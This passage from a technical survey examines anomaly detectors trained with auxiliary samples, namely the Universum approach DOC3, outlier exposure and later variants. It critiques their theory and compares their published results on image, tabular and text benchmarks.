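If u = (1, 0), the Universum sample has the same features as the normal one. Now Σ(γ) = γ/(1 + γ), and the factor is

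√((1 + 0.2γ)/(1 + γ)),

which falls from 1 towards √0.2 ≈ 0.45 as γ grows.

This case is small enough that we can compute the complexity exactly. The constraint wᵀu = 1 lets w move up to 3 units perpendicular to u, because 1² + 3² = 10.

| u | Σ for very large γ | Factor | Limit from Part 2 | Exact complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 6.32 | 6.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.98 | 6.22 | 6.00 |
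| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.89 | 5.66 | 5.20 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.45 | 2.83 | 2.00 |

The constraint reduces the exact complexity slightly even when u and z are perpendicular, a reduction that the formula does not include. It is only slight because fixing the score of u leaves the score of z nearly free. The reduction is largest, in both the formula and the exact values, when the Universum sample u is indistinguishable from the normal sample z, because fixing the score of u then also fixes the score of z.

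Replacing u = (1, 0) with (−1, 0) leaves the factor at 0.45, because the formula contains only the square of zᵀu. The constraint now forces w₁ = −1, so the normal sample scores −1 and has a hinge loss of 2. The first term of Theorem 1 becomes 2/κ, which is at least 2 for any useful κ, so the whole bound is useless despite the lower complexity.

### Checking the proof

The proof of Part 2 replaces the separate constraints on the Universum samples with one constraint on the sum of their squared scores. Each score lies between 1 − Δ and 1 + Δ, so its square can be as large as (1 + Δ)². Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres use Δ² + 1 instead, which is too small unless Δ is zero. At Δ = 0.5, the correct value is 2.25 and theirs is 1.25. Using (1 + Δ)² in K(γ) corrects the formula. The error doesn't affect their experiments, which all use Δ = 0.

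A second error is that the proof drops the absolute value from the definition of complexity, on the grounds that −w satisfies the constraints whenever w does. This is false for DOC3's constraints, because if wᵀu = 1, then (−w)ᵀu = −1, which is not on the boundary. For example, when z = u = (1, 0), every permitted function gives the normal sample a score of 1, so the complexity is 2 with the absolute value and 0 without it.

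The bound still holds because the proof later replaces the set of weight vectors with a larger one. The larger set restricts only ‖w‖² and the sum of squared scores, neither of which changes when w becomes −w. Moving to this set before dropping the absolute value gives the same result without the false claim.

The final step is valid but makes the bound unnecessarily loose when there are many Universum samples. Suppose u = (1, 0) appears m times. The copies add no new constraint, so the class of functions stays the same, yet the factor rises from 0.45 for one copy to 0.63 for two, 0.89 for four, and 1 for five or more. With 1,000 Universum samples and feature vectors of length 1, Λ² would have to exceed 2,000 before the formula gave any improvement. Applying the formula to a few well-chosen Universum samples can avoid this, and is valid because functions in F_univ satisfy the constraint for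 all of them.

### Does lower correlation explain better generalization?

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres draw a different conclusion from Part 2. They write that, loosely speaking, DOC3 searches for a solution that reduces both the hinge loss and the correlation between normal and Universum features, and that lowering the correlation minimises the generalization error.

For fixed features, this reading reverses the effect. K(γ) does not depend on the features, so at any given γ a larger Σ(γ) means a smaller factor and a better bound. Training also cannot lower the correlation in this setting, because Σ(γ) depends only on the feature vectors and γ, and changing w affects neither.

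Their networks do learn the features, however, so training can lower the correlation, as it did in their measurements on textures. They acknowledge that they hold the feature map fixed in the theorem to simplify the analysis and focus on the effect of the loss. They may also be right that the drop is useful. A network that gives bottles and good screws nearly the same features has probably lost much of the information in the images, and one that separates them may have kept details that also reveal scratches.

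That would be a reason to expect fewer misses, but neither theorem measures misses. If training turned u from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and left z unchanged, the limit from Part 2 would rise from 2.83 to 6.32. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres also call Universum samples that resemble the training data too closely "bad" contradictions. Avoiding them is sensible advice for choosing samples, but by the formula in Part 2 they can bring the greatest benefit.

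Part 1 does extend to learned features. The networks that satisfy the Universum constraint are a subset of all networks with the same weight limits, so their complexity cannot be higher. For deep networks, though, both complexities may be too large to give a useful bound. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, the complexity of deep classifiers is probably close to its maximum when the measure counts only right and wrong labels, which makes the bound trivial. Weight limits could give a smaller value for DOC3's networks, but Theorem 2 does not provide one.

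Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres hope that Theorem 1, together with complexity results for deep networks, could eventually help people choose settings such as C_U without any example anomalies. A plant could use such a bound to discard settings that risk too many false alarms. Choosing the setting with the lowest bound would be a mistake, because a detector that accepts every photograph can have a very low bound.

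## Auxiliary samples as negatives

DOC3 places bottles on the boundary of the normal region. A more direct way to use the same pictures is to label them "not a good screw" and train the detector to reject them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, call this outlier exposure. The extra samples, called auxiliary outliers, stand in for anomalies that nobody has collected. A detector trained to reject bottles and many other things may also reject objects that were not in its training data.

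### Outlier exposure for classifiers

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly work with ordinary classifiers for K classes and treat low confidence as the sign of an anomaly. As the example with screws, nuts and washers showed, such a classifier can be 99.7% confident that a bottle is a screw. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training objective:

minimise [average of −ln p_y(x) over labelled samples] + λ × [average of −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x′) over auxiliary outliers]

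Here pₖ(x) is the confidence in class k, and y is the correct class of x. The first term is the standard classification loss. The second is smallest when all K confidences equal 1/K. For the bottle with outputs 8, 2 and 1, the second term is 4.34, while equal confidences would give the minimum, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Training therefore lowers the classifier's confidence on the bottle towards one third, far below its confidence on a typical screw.

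In the image experiments, λ was 0.5, and most networks trained for ten extra epochs with auxiliary outliers. For the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house number classifiers, these outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. For the Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects) and Places365 (photographs of scenes) classifiers, they came from a larger ImageNet collection. The test anomalies came from other datasets. The false alarm rates in the table are for thresholds that catch 95% of anomalies, and all values are percentages.

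| Normal data | AUC before | AUC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 |

The method also works without class labels. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the probability density of images, on CIFAR-10. It gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, so its AUC for detecting house numbers was only 15.8%. They then added a hinge loss that compares a normal image x with an auxiliary image x′:

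max(0, P + s(x) − s(x′))

P is the number of pixels, and s is the negative logarithm of an image's density, so less likely images have higher scores. The loss reaches zero only when the auxiliary image's score is at least P higher than the normal image's. After this training, the AUC on house numbers was 75.8%, and the average AUC over eight kinds of anomaly rose from 65.8% to 83.7%.

### One-class versions

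The one-class hinge objective needs only one more term to include auxiliary outliers:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)) + C_A Σⱼ max(0, 1 + f(xⱼ′))

This is the loss of an ordinary two-class support vector machine, with the label +1 for good screws and −1 for bottles. The constant C_A weights the bottles' loss, which is zero only at scores of −1 or lower. The score can include an adjustable constant b again, because the useless solution w = 0 and b = 1, which previously minimized the loss, now gives every bottle a loss of 2. The usual threshold is 0, halfway between the two targets.

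This loss penalises complete feature collapse, like Dhar and Cherkassky's penalty and unlike DOC3's. A network that gives every image the same score has a loss of at least 2 for each pair of screw and bottle images.

However, the accepted region is still a half-space with no far side. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, replace it with a ball around the origin of the feature space. Their hypersphere classifier uses the squared distance d(x) = ‖φ(x)‖² and treats exp(−d(x)) as the probability that x is normal. With N samples in total, the standard classification loss becomes

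minimise (1/N) [Σᵢ d(xᵢ) − Σⱼ ln(1 − exp(−d(xⱼ′)))]

The first sum runs over normal samples and the second over auxiliary outliers. Without outliers, the objective is that of Deep SVDD with its centre at the origin.

The hypersphere classifier modifies Deep SAD (Deep Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection), an earlier method from the same group. Deep SAD also pulls normal samples towards a centre c, but it penalises a known anomaly x′ by a constant times the inverse squared distance, 1/‖φ(x′) − c‖². The table compares the two penalties with this constant set to 1.

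| Squared distance from centre | Normal sample, both methods | Outlier, hypersphere classifier | Outlier, Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.35 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Both penalties grow without limit as an outlier approaches the centre, so neither method can map everything to that point. Deep SAD keeps pushing distant outliers further away, whereas the hypersphere classifier soon stops. In their main experiments, Ruff and colleagues replaced the squared distance with √(‖φ(x)‖² + 1) − 1, which grows more slowly for distant samples. On CIFAR-10, this change raised the mean AUC from 94.5% to 96.1%.

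They then compared these methods with a plain two-class classifier in one-vs-rest tests. The table gives mean AUC in percent. GT+ is a successor to GEOM, which learns to recognise how an image has been transformed.

| Method | Auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | no | 64.8 | – |
| GT+ | no | 90.1 | – |
| GT+ | yes | 95.6 | 85.7 |
| Deep SAD | yes | 94.5 | 96.7 |
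| Hypersphere classifier | yes | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| Two-class classifier | yes | 96.1 | 97.7 |

Auxiliary images make a much bigger difference than the choice of one-class loss. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with them were again small LeNet-type designs, but their AUC was about 30 points higher than Deep SVDD's. Random cropping, flipping and similar changes to the training images explain only a small part of this gain, since the hypersphere classifier still reached an AUC of 91.8% without these changes.

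The two-class classifier worked surprisingly well. Auxiliary outliers cannot represent every possible anomaly, so one would expect a compact region around the normal data to work better, as it did in a two-dimensional example by Ruff and colleagues. Their two-class classifier also reached 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet, much higher than the 87.3% and 56.1% published earlier for a similar classifier. They could not confirm the cause of the gap because the earlier code was not public, but they suspect that the earlier training batches did not contain equal numbers of normal and auxiliary images.

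The ImageNet result is cleaner evidence than the CIFAR-10 result because its auxiliary set excluded whole categories, including all those in the test. The CIFAR-10 auxiliary set excluded only the CIFAR images, so other pictures of frogs or trucks could remain among the 80 million images. This raises the same doubt as pretraining on the test categories.

### Reject the bottle or stay undecided?

DOC3 and the binary hinge loss set different target scores for a bottle. The table shows the loss at three scores, with Δ = 0 for DOC3, and the direction in which training pushes each score.

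| Bottle's score | DOC3 loss | DOC3 pushes the score | Binary hinge loss | Binary hinge pushes the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.7 | down | 2.7 | down |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | up | 1.4 | down |
| −1 | 2 | up | 0 | nowhere |

The binary hinge assigns zero loss to a bottle scored −1, but DOC3 gives it the largest of its three losses. DOC3 trains the detector to neither accept nor reject bottles, whereas outlier exposure trains it to reject them.

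The uniform target for classifiers and DOC3's target both represent indecision, but they lead to different results for the bottle. When a classifier gives screw, nut and washer equal probability, its confidence is one third, the lowest possible value, which puts the bottle at the anomalous end of the scale. In DOC3, an undecided output puts the bottle exactly at the threshold, where it counts as normal.

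The better target depends on the anomalies. Suppose two binary features describe each object. The first is 1 if the object has a thread, and the second is 1 if its surface is smooth. A good screw is (1, 1), a scratched screw is (1, 0) and a glass bottle is (0, 1). The training set contains only good screws and bottles, and C, C_U and C_A are large enough for every sample to meet its target.

| Detector | w | b | Accepts from | Good screw | Scratched screw | Bottle |
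|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hinge, no bottles | (0.5, 0.5) | none | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DOC3 | (0, 1) | none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary hinge | (2, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The binary hinge accepts the scratched screw and rejects the bottle. It does not use the surface, because the thread alone separates screws from bottles. DOC3 rejects the scratched screw and accepts the bottle, because it uses the smoothness that screws and bottles share and not the thread, which differs between them. The plain detector happens to reject both the scratched screw and the bottle, but its gap between good and scratched screws is half as large as DOC3's.

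DOC3 loses its advantage if the bottle has a rough surface and no thread. This bottle is (0, 0), which scores zero under DOC3 whatever w is, so it has no effect on the solution and DOC3 gives the same result as the plain hinge. With rough bottles as negatives, the binary hinge learns to use smoothness as well as the thread. It finds w = (1, 1) and b = −1, which gives good screws a score of 1, scratched screws 0 and rough bottles −1.

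If the plant needs to flag anything foreign on the belt, the network should be trained to reject bottles. If bottles never reach the camera and the task is to find scratches, training on bottles matters only for how it changes the network's sensitivity to scratches. DOC3's target makes sense when bottles and good screws differ only in ways unrelated to scratches, and outlier exposure makes sense when the features that identify bottles also reveal damage. A plant with both problems could train two detectors and flag whatever either one rejects.

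### How many auxiliary samples are enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues often used about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, or some 800,000 pictures, as outliers in their image experiments. Using only 50,000 made almost no difference, and the variety of the outliers mattered more. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 categories and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUC, depends on how rare anomalies are. It was 78.5% with ten categories, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further categories barely helped. When they instead used the ten categories of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, the outliers hardly helped.

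Ruff and colleagues needed far fewer images. With 64 auxiliary images, a two-class classifier beat the previous best result of 85.7% on their ImageNet test. On CIFAR-10, 128 were enough to compete with the best methods that used no auxiliary images. The hypersphere classifier did better with very few auxiliary images, and the two-class classifier overtook it as the number grew. Even a single category could be useful. A network trained to tell cars from beavers detected anomalies competitively when cars were the normal class and the anomalies included no beavers.

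They suggest that a few photographs are so effective as negatives because each contains patterns at many scales, from overall shapes to fine texture. To test this, they blurred the 64 auxiliary images and left the normal ones sharp. The AUC fell quickly even with slight blurring. This fits their explanation, but blurring also lets the network separate the two groups by sharpness alone. On handwritten digits, which have little fine texture, the hypersphere classifier beat the two-class classifier at every level of blurring and for any number of auxiliary categories.

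*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) extended the question to few, one and even zero outlier images. The results with 64 and 128 images come from one-vs-rest tests, which do not measure how well a detector finds scratches. Ruff and colleagues themselves recommend moving to harder tests such as MVTec AD.

A detector should ideally work without any auxiliary samples and improve as they become available. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed for text. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a feature vector, and a common approach is to average these vectors over the whole text. The average can hide an anomaly. For example, if normal texts have two tokens with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and anomalies have (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both averages are (0, 0).

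AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted averages. Each has a learned vector w, gives more weight to tokens that match w, and projects the result onto w. The squared distance d² adds up the squared differences between these projections and the corresponding values for the whole training set. With auxiliary texts, the loss has the form of the hypersphere classifier:

minimise (1/N) [Σᵢ d²(xᵢ) − λ Σⱼ ln(1 − exp(−d²(xⱼ′)))]

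Without auxiliary texts, only the first sum remains, and training can collapse by setting every w to zero, which makes all distances zero. In this case, Hofmann and colleagues prevent collapse by adding the term −Σ ln ‖w‖², which grows without limit as any w approaches zero.

AP-OOD was tested on a model that summarises BBC news articles, with other news sources, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as anomalies. Without auxiliary texts, and at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal texts, it missed 4.7% of anomalies on average, compared with 27.8% for Deep SVDD, the best older method. When up to 10,000 general web texts were added as auxiliary data, AP-OOD's AUC rose with the number of texts and stayed above that of Deep SAD and two other detectors at every number tested. Detection was much harder in translation, where AP-OOD without auxiliary texts missed 70.4% of anomalies and the best older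 method missed 77.1%.

### How near should they be?

Auxiliary outliers do not have to resemble the anomalies that the detector will encounter. Training the house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis and other icons. At thresholds that catch 95% of these icons, the false alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

The outliers' similarity to the normal data matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues first tried normal images with added noise as outliers. The network quickly learned to recognise the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. They also tried artificial images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, these raised the AUC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

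In text experiments, processing the auxiliary texts to look more like the normal ones improved detection significantly. Without this step, the network could separate the two by cues such as formatting, without learning anything about their content. Putting more weight on the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but made it slightly worse for simple ones such as noise. A mixture of near and distant outliers is therefore safer than only the nearest ones.

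### Softer targets and separate subspaces

Recent work has also changed what the network learns from auxiliary outliers. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that uniform targets are too strong. If the classes are truck, cat and dog, for example, a uniform target for a school bus discards the information that it is more like a truck than a cat. The paper proves that training with uniform targets shrinks the differences between an outlier's class outputs.

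Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE) uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target. It divides the outputs by a temperature T before computing the confidences. If the outputs for the bus are 4, 1 and 1, its confidences are 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. At T = 4, they become 51%, 24% and 24%, so truck still has the highest confidence. T is learned along with the network and kept between 1 and 10.

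The theoretical case for using softer targets instead of uniform ones is weak. Wan and colleagues define the separation margin as the average score of normal samples minus that of anomalies, and argue that uniform targets make it smaller than it could be. But their theorem gives only an upper limit on the margin, and reducing that limit does not show that the margin itself is smaller. If the score is the highest class confidence, a uniform prediction over K classes gives an outlier the lowest possible score, 1/K, which makes the margin to those outliers as large as possible for fixed scores on normal samples. Softer targets can help only through their effect on normal samples or on anomalies outside the auxiliary set.

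The experimental gains are modest but consistent. The table gives the percentage of anomalies missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. "Near" anomalies are similar images from new categories, and "far" anomalies are less similar images, such as digits or textures.

| Normal data | Anomalies | No auxiliary images | Uniform targets | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
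| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.7 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.7 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 54.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 35.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

The AOE column uses the version that trains the network and T together. The paper's abstract reports the better of two versions for each setting, which makes the gains up to 0.4 points larger. LogitNorm, a training method that uses no auxiliary images, missed only 25.3% of far anomalies for ImageNet.

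Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work with the features instead of the class outputs. Their method, RecOE, learns one low-dimensional subspace for normal features and another for auxiliary ones. It rescales each feature vector to length 1, subtracts the average of the relevant group, and measures how much of the vector lies outside each subspace. These two reconstruction errors, E_in and E_aux, give the score

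S(x) = E_aux(x) − E_in(x).

Ignoring the averages, suppose the normal subspace is the horizontal axis and the auxiliary one is the vertical axis. The feature vector (0.8, 0.6) has E_in = 0.36 and E_aux = 0.64, so its score is 0.28, on the normal side. The vector (0.6, 0.8) has a score of −0.28.

Training reduces each sample's error in its own subspace and adds a hinge loss, max(0, m − E), where E is the sample's error in the other subspace. A good screw therefore has no hinge loss once at least m of its squared length lies outside the bottles' subspace. Another term discourages overlap between the two subspaces. Removing the hinge loss raised the miss rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 29.2%, again at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

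Ordinary outlier exposure missed 13.8% in the same test. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as normal data, RecOE cut the miss rate from 61.9% to 36.3% and raised the AUC from 81.6% to 91.1%. A version with only the normal subspace missed 38.2%, so most of this improvement does not depend on having two subspaces. RecOE did especially well on near anomalies. On far ones, it missed 31.5%, more than the 27.9% missed by Mahalanobis++, a distance method that uses no auxiliary images.

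### Learning the dataset instead of the object

When the auxiliary images come from a different collection, a network can distinguish them from the normal images by cropping, compression or colour. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that outlier exposure can overfit to such differences and ignore what the images show. Downloaded collections may also contain normal objects. If the bottle pictures used to train a screw detector include a few good screws, outlier exposure trains the detector to reject good screws.

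The tests address both problems. The normal data are CIFAR-10, and the auxiliary set is an unlabelled mixture from Tiny ImageNet that includes some CIFAR-10 categories. At test time, any image of one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories counts as normal, so a dog from another dataset is normal.

Their method, Predictive Sample Assignment (PSA), sorts the unlabelled images during training:

1. Train on labelled images for 30 epochs.
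2. Compute the score ln Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) for each labelled image, where fₖ is the output for class k. Use the 30th and 90th percentiles of these scores as thresholds.
3. Treat an unlabelled image above the upper threshold as normal and give it the class that the network predicts. Treat one below the lower threshold as an outlier with a uniform target. Leave out everything in between.
4. Repeat the sorting as the network improves, then train again on the final selection.

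Another loss pulls features of the same class together and treats all selected outliers as one extra class. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, PSA missed 13.1% of anomalies. Ordinary outlier exposure missed 50.5%, slightly more than the 46.0% missed by a classifier trained without auxiliary images. Assigning every unlabelled image to one of the two groups raised PSA's miss rate to 20.5%. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, PSA missed 60.4% and ordinary outlier exposure missed 80.1%.

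These results show that outlier exposure can fail badly with an unsorted auxiliary set, but not whether the cause was wrongly labelled images, differences between datasets, or both.

Part of the benefit in the AOE table may come from recognising the source of an image. For CIFAR-100, uniform targets cut the miss rate on near anomalies from 54.8% to 30.7%, but on far anomalies only from 58.7% to 54.8%. The auxiliary images came from Tiny ImageNet, as did some of the near anomalies, though from different categories. In the ImageNet test, where normal and auxiliary images came from the same collection, the miss rate on near anomalies fell by only 2.2 points. Both patterns fit this explanation, although the tests also differ in difficulty.

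Shen and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to removing this cue, with 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. RecOE had clearly outperformed ordinary outlier exposure in the other tests. Here its miss rate was still lower, 63.6% compared with 69.2%, but its AUC was also lower, 80.8% compared with 85.8%.

A factory can avoid much of this problem by photographing the bottles with the same camera, under the same lamp and on the same belt as the screws. The network then has fewer cues for separating them other than the objects themselves.

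## What the experiments with Universum samples found

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres compared the two uses of extra samples. In their image experiments, they trained the plain hinge detector, the binary hinge detector with the extra samples as negatives, and DOC3, all with the same small network. DOC3 had a higher average AUC than the plain detector in 29 of 32 comparisons. Its advantage over the binary detector is less certain, and it disappears on average when the extra samples are pictures of other products, the kind a factory is most likely to have.

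### Tables of measurements

The first tests used three datasets of measurements that Goyal and colleagues had used for DROCC. One is used to detect patients with an underactive thyroid, and another to detect irregular heartbeats. The third describes abalones, a kind of sea snail, with age classes 8 to 10 as normal and 3 and 21 as anomalies. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres scaled every feature to between −1 and 1 and drew Universum samples uniformly at random from the same range. The table gives average F1 scores. PLAD is a 2022 method by Cai and Fan designed to make DROCC more stable.

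| Method | Thyroid | Arrhythmia | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| DROCC | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| PLAD | 0.76 | 0.71 | – |
| DOC3 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

DOC3 leads clearly on the abalone dataset and slightly on arrhythmia. But the comparison does not include the plain hinge detector, so we can't tell whether the noise helped. The scaling also differs from the one Goyal and colleagues used for the older methods. On the two datasets where DOC3 came first, the selected ratio C_U/C was only 0.001 and 0.01, so each noise sample had very little weight. On thyroid, where the ratio was 5, DOC3 did worse than DROCC.

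Uniform noise is also a questionable Universum for data with few features. Some of the random points could describe a real abalone, normal or anomalous, and Definition 2 excludes both kinds from the Universum.

### CIFAR-10 with random noise

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres used noise for CIFAR-10 too, because they thought the dataset had no natural Universum samples. Photographs of other things, such as beavers, would also have met Definition 2, since no beavers appear in the test. They scaled real pixels to between −1 and 1 and drew each noise pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 32% of the noise values fall outside the range of real pixels.

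The table shows the average AUC, in percent, over ten runs. The last two columns are for DROCC-LF, the extension of DROCC that accepts extra samples.

| Normal class | Plain hinge | Noise as negatives | DOC3 | DROCC-LF, negatives | DROCC-LF, Universum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 76.8 | 69.5 | 81.3 | 91.9 | 96.8 |
| Car | 62.6 | 73.1 | 74.2 | 70.5 | 88.2 |
| Bird | 52.1 | 67.3 | 69.0 | 70.9 | 79.8 |
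| Cat | 60.4 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Deer | 62.3 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| Dog | 61.9 | 67.3 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 84.9 |
| Frog | 76.3 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 74.1 | 87.4 |
| Horse | 59.8 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| Ship | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 93.4 |
| Truck | 74.9 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| Mean | 66.0 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 75.3 | 83.5 |

DOC3 beats the plain hinge in every class, by margins ranging from 1.1 points for dogs to 16.9 for birds. Some of this gain may come from weaker weight decay. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres describe a search over λ = 0.5 and 1 for the plain detector, and over 0.05 and 0.1 for DOC3. The selected settings follow this pattern for every class except trucks, so the weight penalty was usually five to twenty times smaller for DOC3.

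DOC3's lead over negatives averages 2.5 points and comes almost entirely from aeroplanes and ships. In the other eight classes, it averages only 0.25 points. The result for aeroplanes also reflects unstable training with negatives, where the standard deviation across runs was 14.5 points, compared with 0.5 for DOC3.

This was a weak test of outlier exposure, since noise is a poor substitute for images of other objects. Ruff and colleagues' two-class classifier reached 96.1% with real photographs as negatives, though some of these may have come from the test categories. PLAD's published results average 75.1% without any extra samples, which is also higher than DOC3.

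For a linear detector working on raw pixels, noise images work as extra weight decay. The score of a noise image is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖, so the average of |1 − wᵀx*| depends only on ‖w‖ and increases with it. This agrees with Weston and colleagues' finding that random noise barely improved their digit classifier. In DOC3, any benefit beyond weight decay has to come from how noise changes the learned features, which Theorem 2's formula does not cover.

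The results for DROCC-LF are much stronger. Its average rises from 75.3% to 83.5% when the noise samples are used as Universum samples instead of negatives, and nine of the ten classes improve. This may be because DROCC-LF already has a second class, the artificial anomalies it generates near normal samples. The noise can then lie between two classes, as in Vapnik's original method. However, the Universum version also replaces the cross-entropy loss with a smooth version of the hinge loss, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from that change.

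### Fashion-MNIST

The tests on clothing used the same kind of noise. These are the averages over the ten classes:

| Method | Mean AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain hinge | 80.9 |
| Noise as negatives | 87.6 |
| DOC3 | 89.5 |
| PLAD, re-run | 89.6 |
| Isolation forest | 91.5 |
| DROCC-LF, negatives | 91.8 |
| DROCC-LF, Universum | 93.0 |

DOC3 again beats the plain hinge in all ten classes, and it beats negatives in eight. But the settings in the first comparison differ even more than on CIFAR-10. For trousers, the plain detector used λ = 2 and a learning rate of 0.0001, while DOC3 used λ = 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.005. Because Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres compared the methods at the best settings they found for each, the result is little evidence of the effect of the Universum term alone.

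Isolation forest, a 2008 method that uses no neural network, averages two points higher than DOC3. It splits the data at random values and treats inputs that are easy to separate from the rest as anomalies. DROCC-LF with Universum samples does slightly worse than isolation forest on dresses, sneakers and bags, and slightly worse than DROCC-LF with negatives on shirts, although Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres write that it beats the baselines in every class.

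### Defects in four textures

The tests on MVTec AD are the most relevant to a factory, because their anomalies are real defects and two of the three kinds of Universum are real images. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres trained detectors for carpet, leather, tile and wood, but not for screws, their own motivating example. They shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which can erase a fine scratch.

Each detector had three possible sets of extra samples:

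- Random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.
- Pictures of seven kinds of object: bottles, cables, capsules, hazelnuts, metal nuts, pills and transistors.
- Pictures of the other three textures.

The table shows the average AUC over ten runs, in percent. "Neg." means that the extra samples were negatives.

| Texture | Plain hinge | Noise, neg. | Noise, DOC3 | Objects, neg. | Objects, DOC3 | Textures, neg. | Textures, DOC3 |
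|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 81.1 | 56.5 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 49.2 | 81.1 |
| Leather | 62.7 | 64.8 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 39.8 | 62.4 |
| Tile | 62.3 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| Wood | 40.6 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 70.9 | 69.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| Mean | 61.7 | 67.3 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 51.2 | 64.2 |

DOC3 leads in seven of the twelve pairings and trails in five, though Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres describe its results as "consistent improvements" over negatives. One of the seven leads, for wood with noise, is only 0.6 points.

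Two of DOC3's large leads come from cases where the extra samples did not help it. With other textures as Universum, it scores 81.1% on carpet and 62.4% on leather, about the same as the plain hinge. It leads in both cases because using these samples as negatives made the detector much worse. For carpet, the selected C_U/C was 10⁻⁵, which almost switches the Universum term off.

Compared with the plain hinge, DOC3 never lost more than 0.7 points, while using the extra samples as negatives lost up to 31.9. That could be a practical advantage if a plant doesn't know whether its extra samples are any good. But Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres chose C_U/C using the results on the test anomalies, and the settings they list for negatives contain no such ratio. They could therefore reduce the weight of bad samples for DOC3 but not for the other method. A fair test of robustness would give both methods an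 adjustable weight.

With pictures of objects, DOC3 and labelling the objects as negatives are practically tied on average. DOC3 is ahead on carpet and tile, and negatives are ahead on leather and wood. On leather, all three detectors used the same λ and learning rate, and the AUC was 62.7% for the plain hinge, 83.1% for DOC3 and 89.6% for negatives. With noise instead of objects, DOC3 reached 82.9% on leather at the same settings. These matched comparisons are the best evidence that the Universum term itself can help. They also suggest that, for leather, it helps less than labelling objects as negatives.

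The test sets are small. The one for wood has 19 good pieces and 60 defective ones. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 83% on a set of this size has a sampling error of about five points, and repeating the training ten times on the same test images does not reduce it. A lead of one or two points on a single texture is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres also compare their detectors with published results for six older methods, most of which use more advanced networks. The older results come from single runs, so the comparison uses the best of their own ten runs, which favours DOC3. On leather, for example, DOC3 with objects has a best score of 93.5%, compared with 86% for the best older method, but its average is only 83.1%. Its best score on tile is 77.0%, which they call comparable to the older methods, although one of those reached 91%. The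 clearest success is on carpet, where the best older result was 71%, but the plain hinge had already beaten that with 81.1%.

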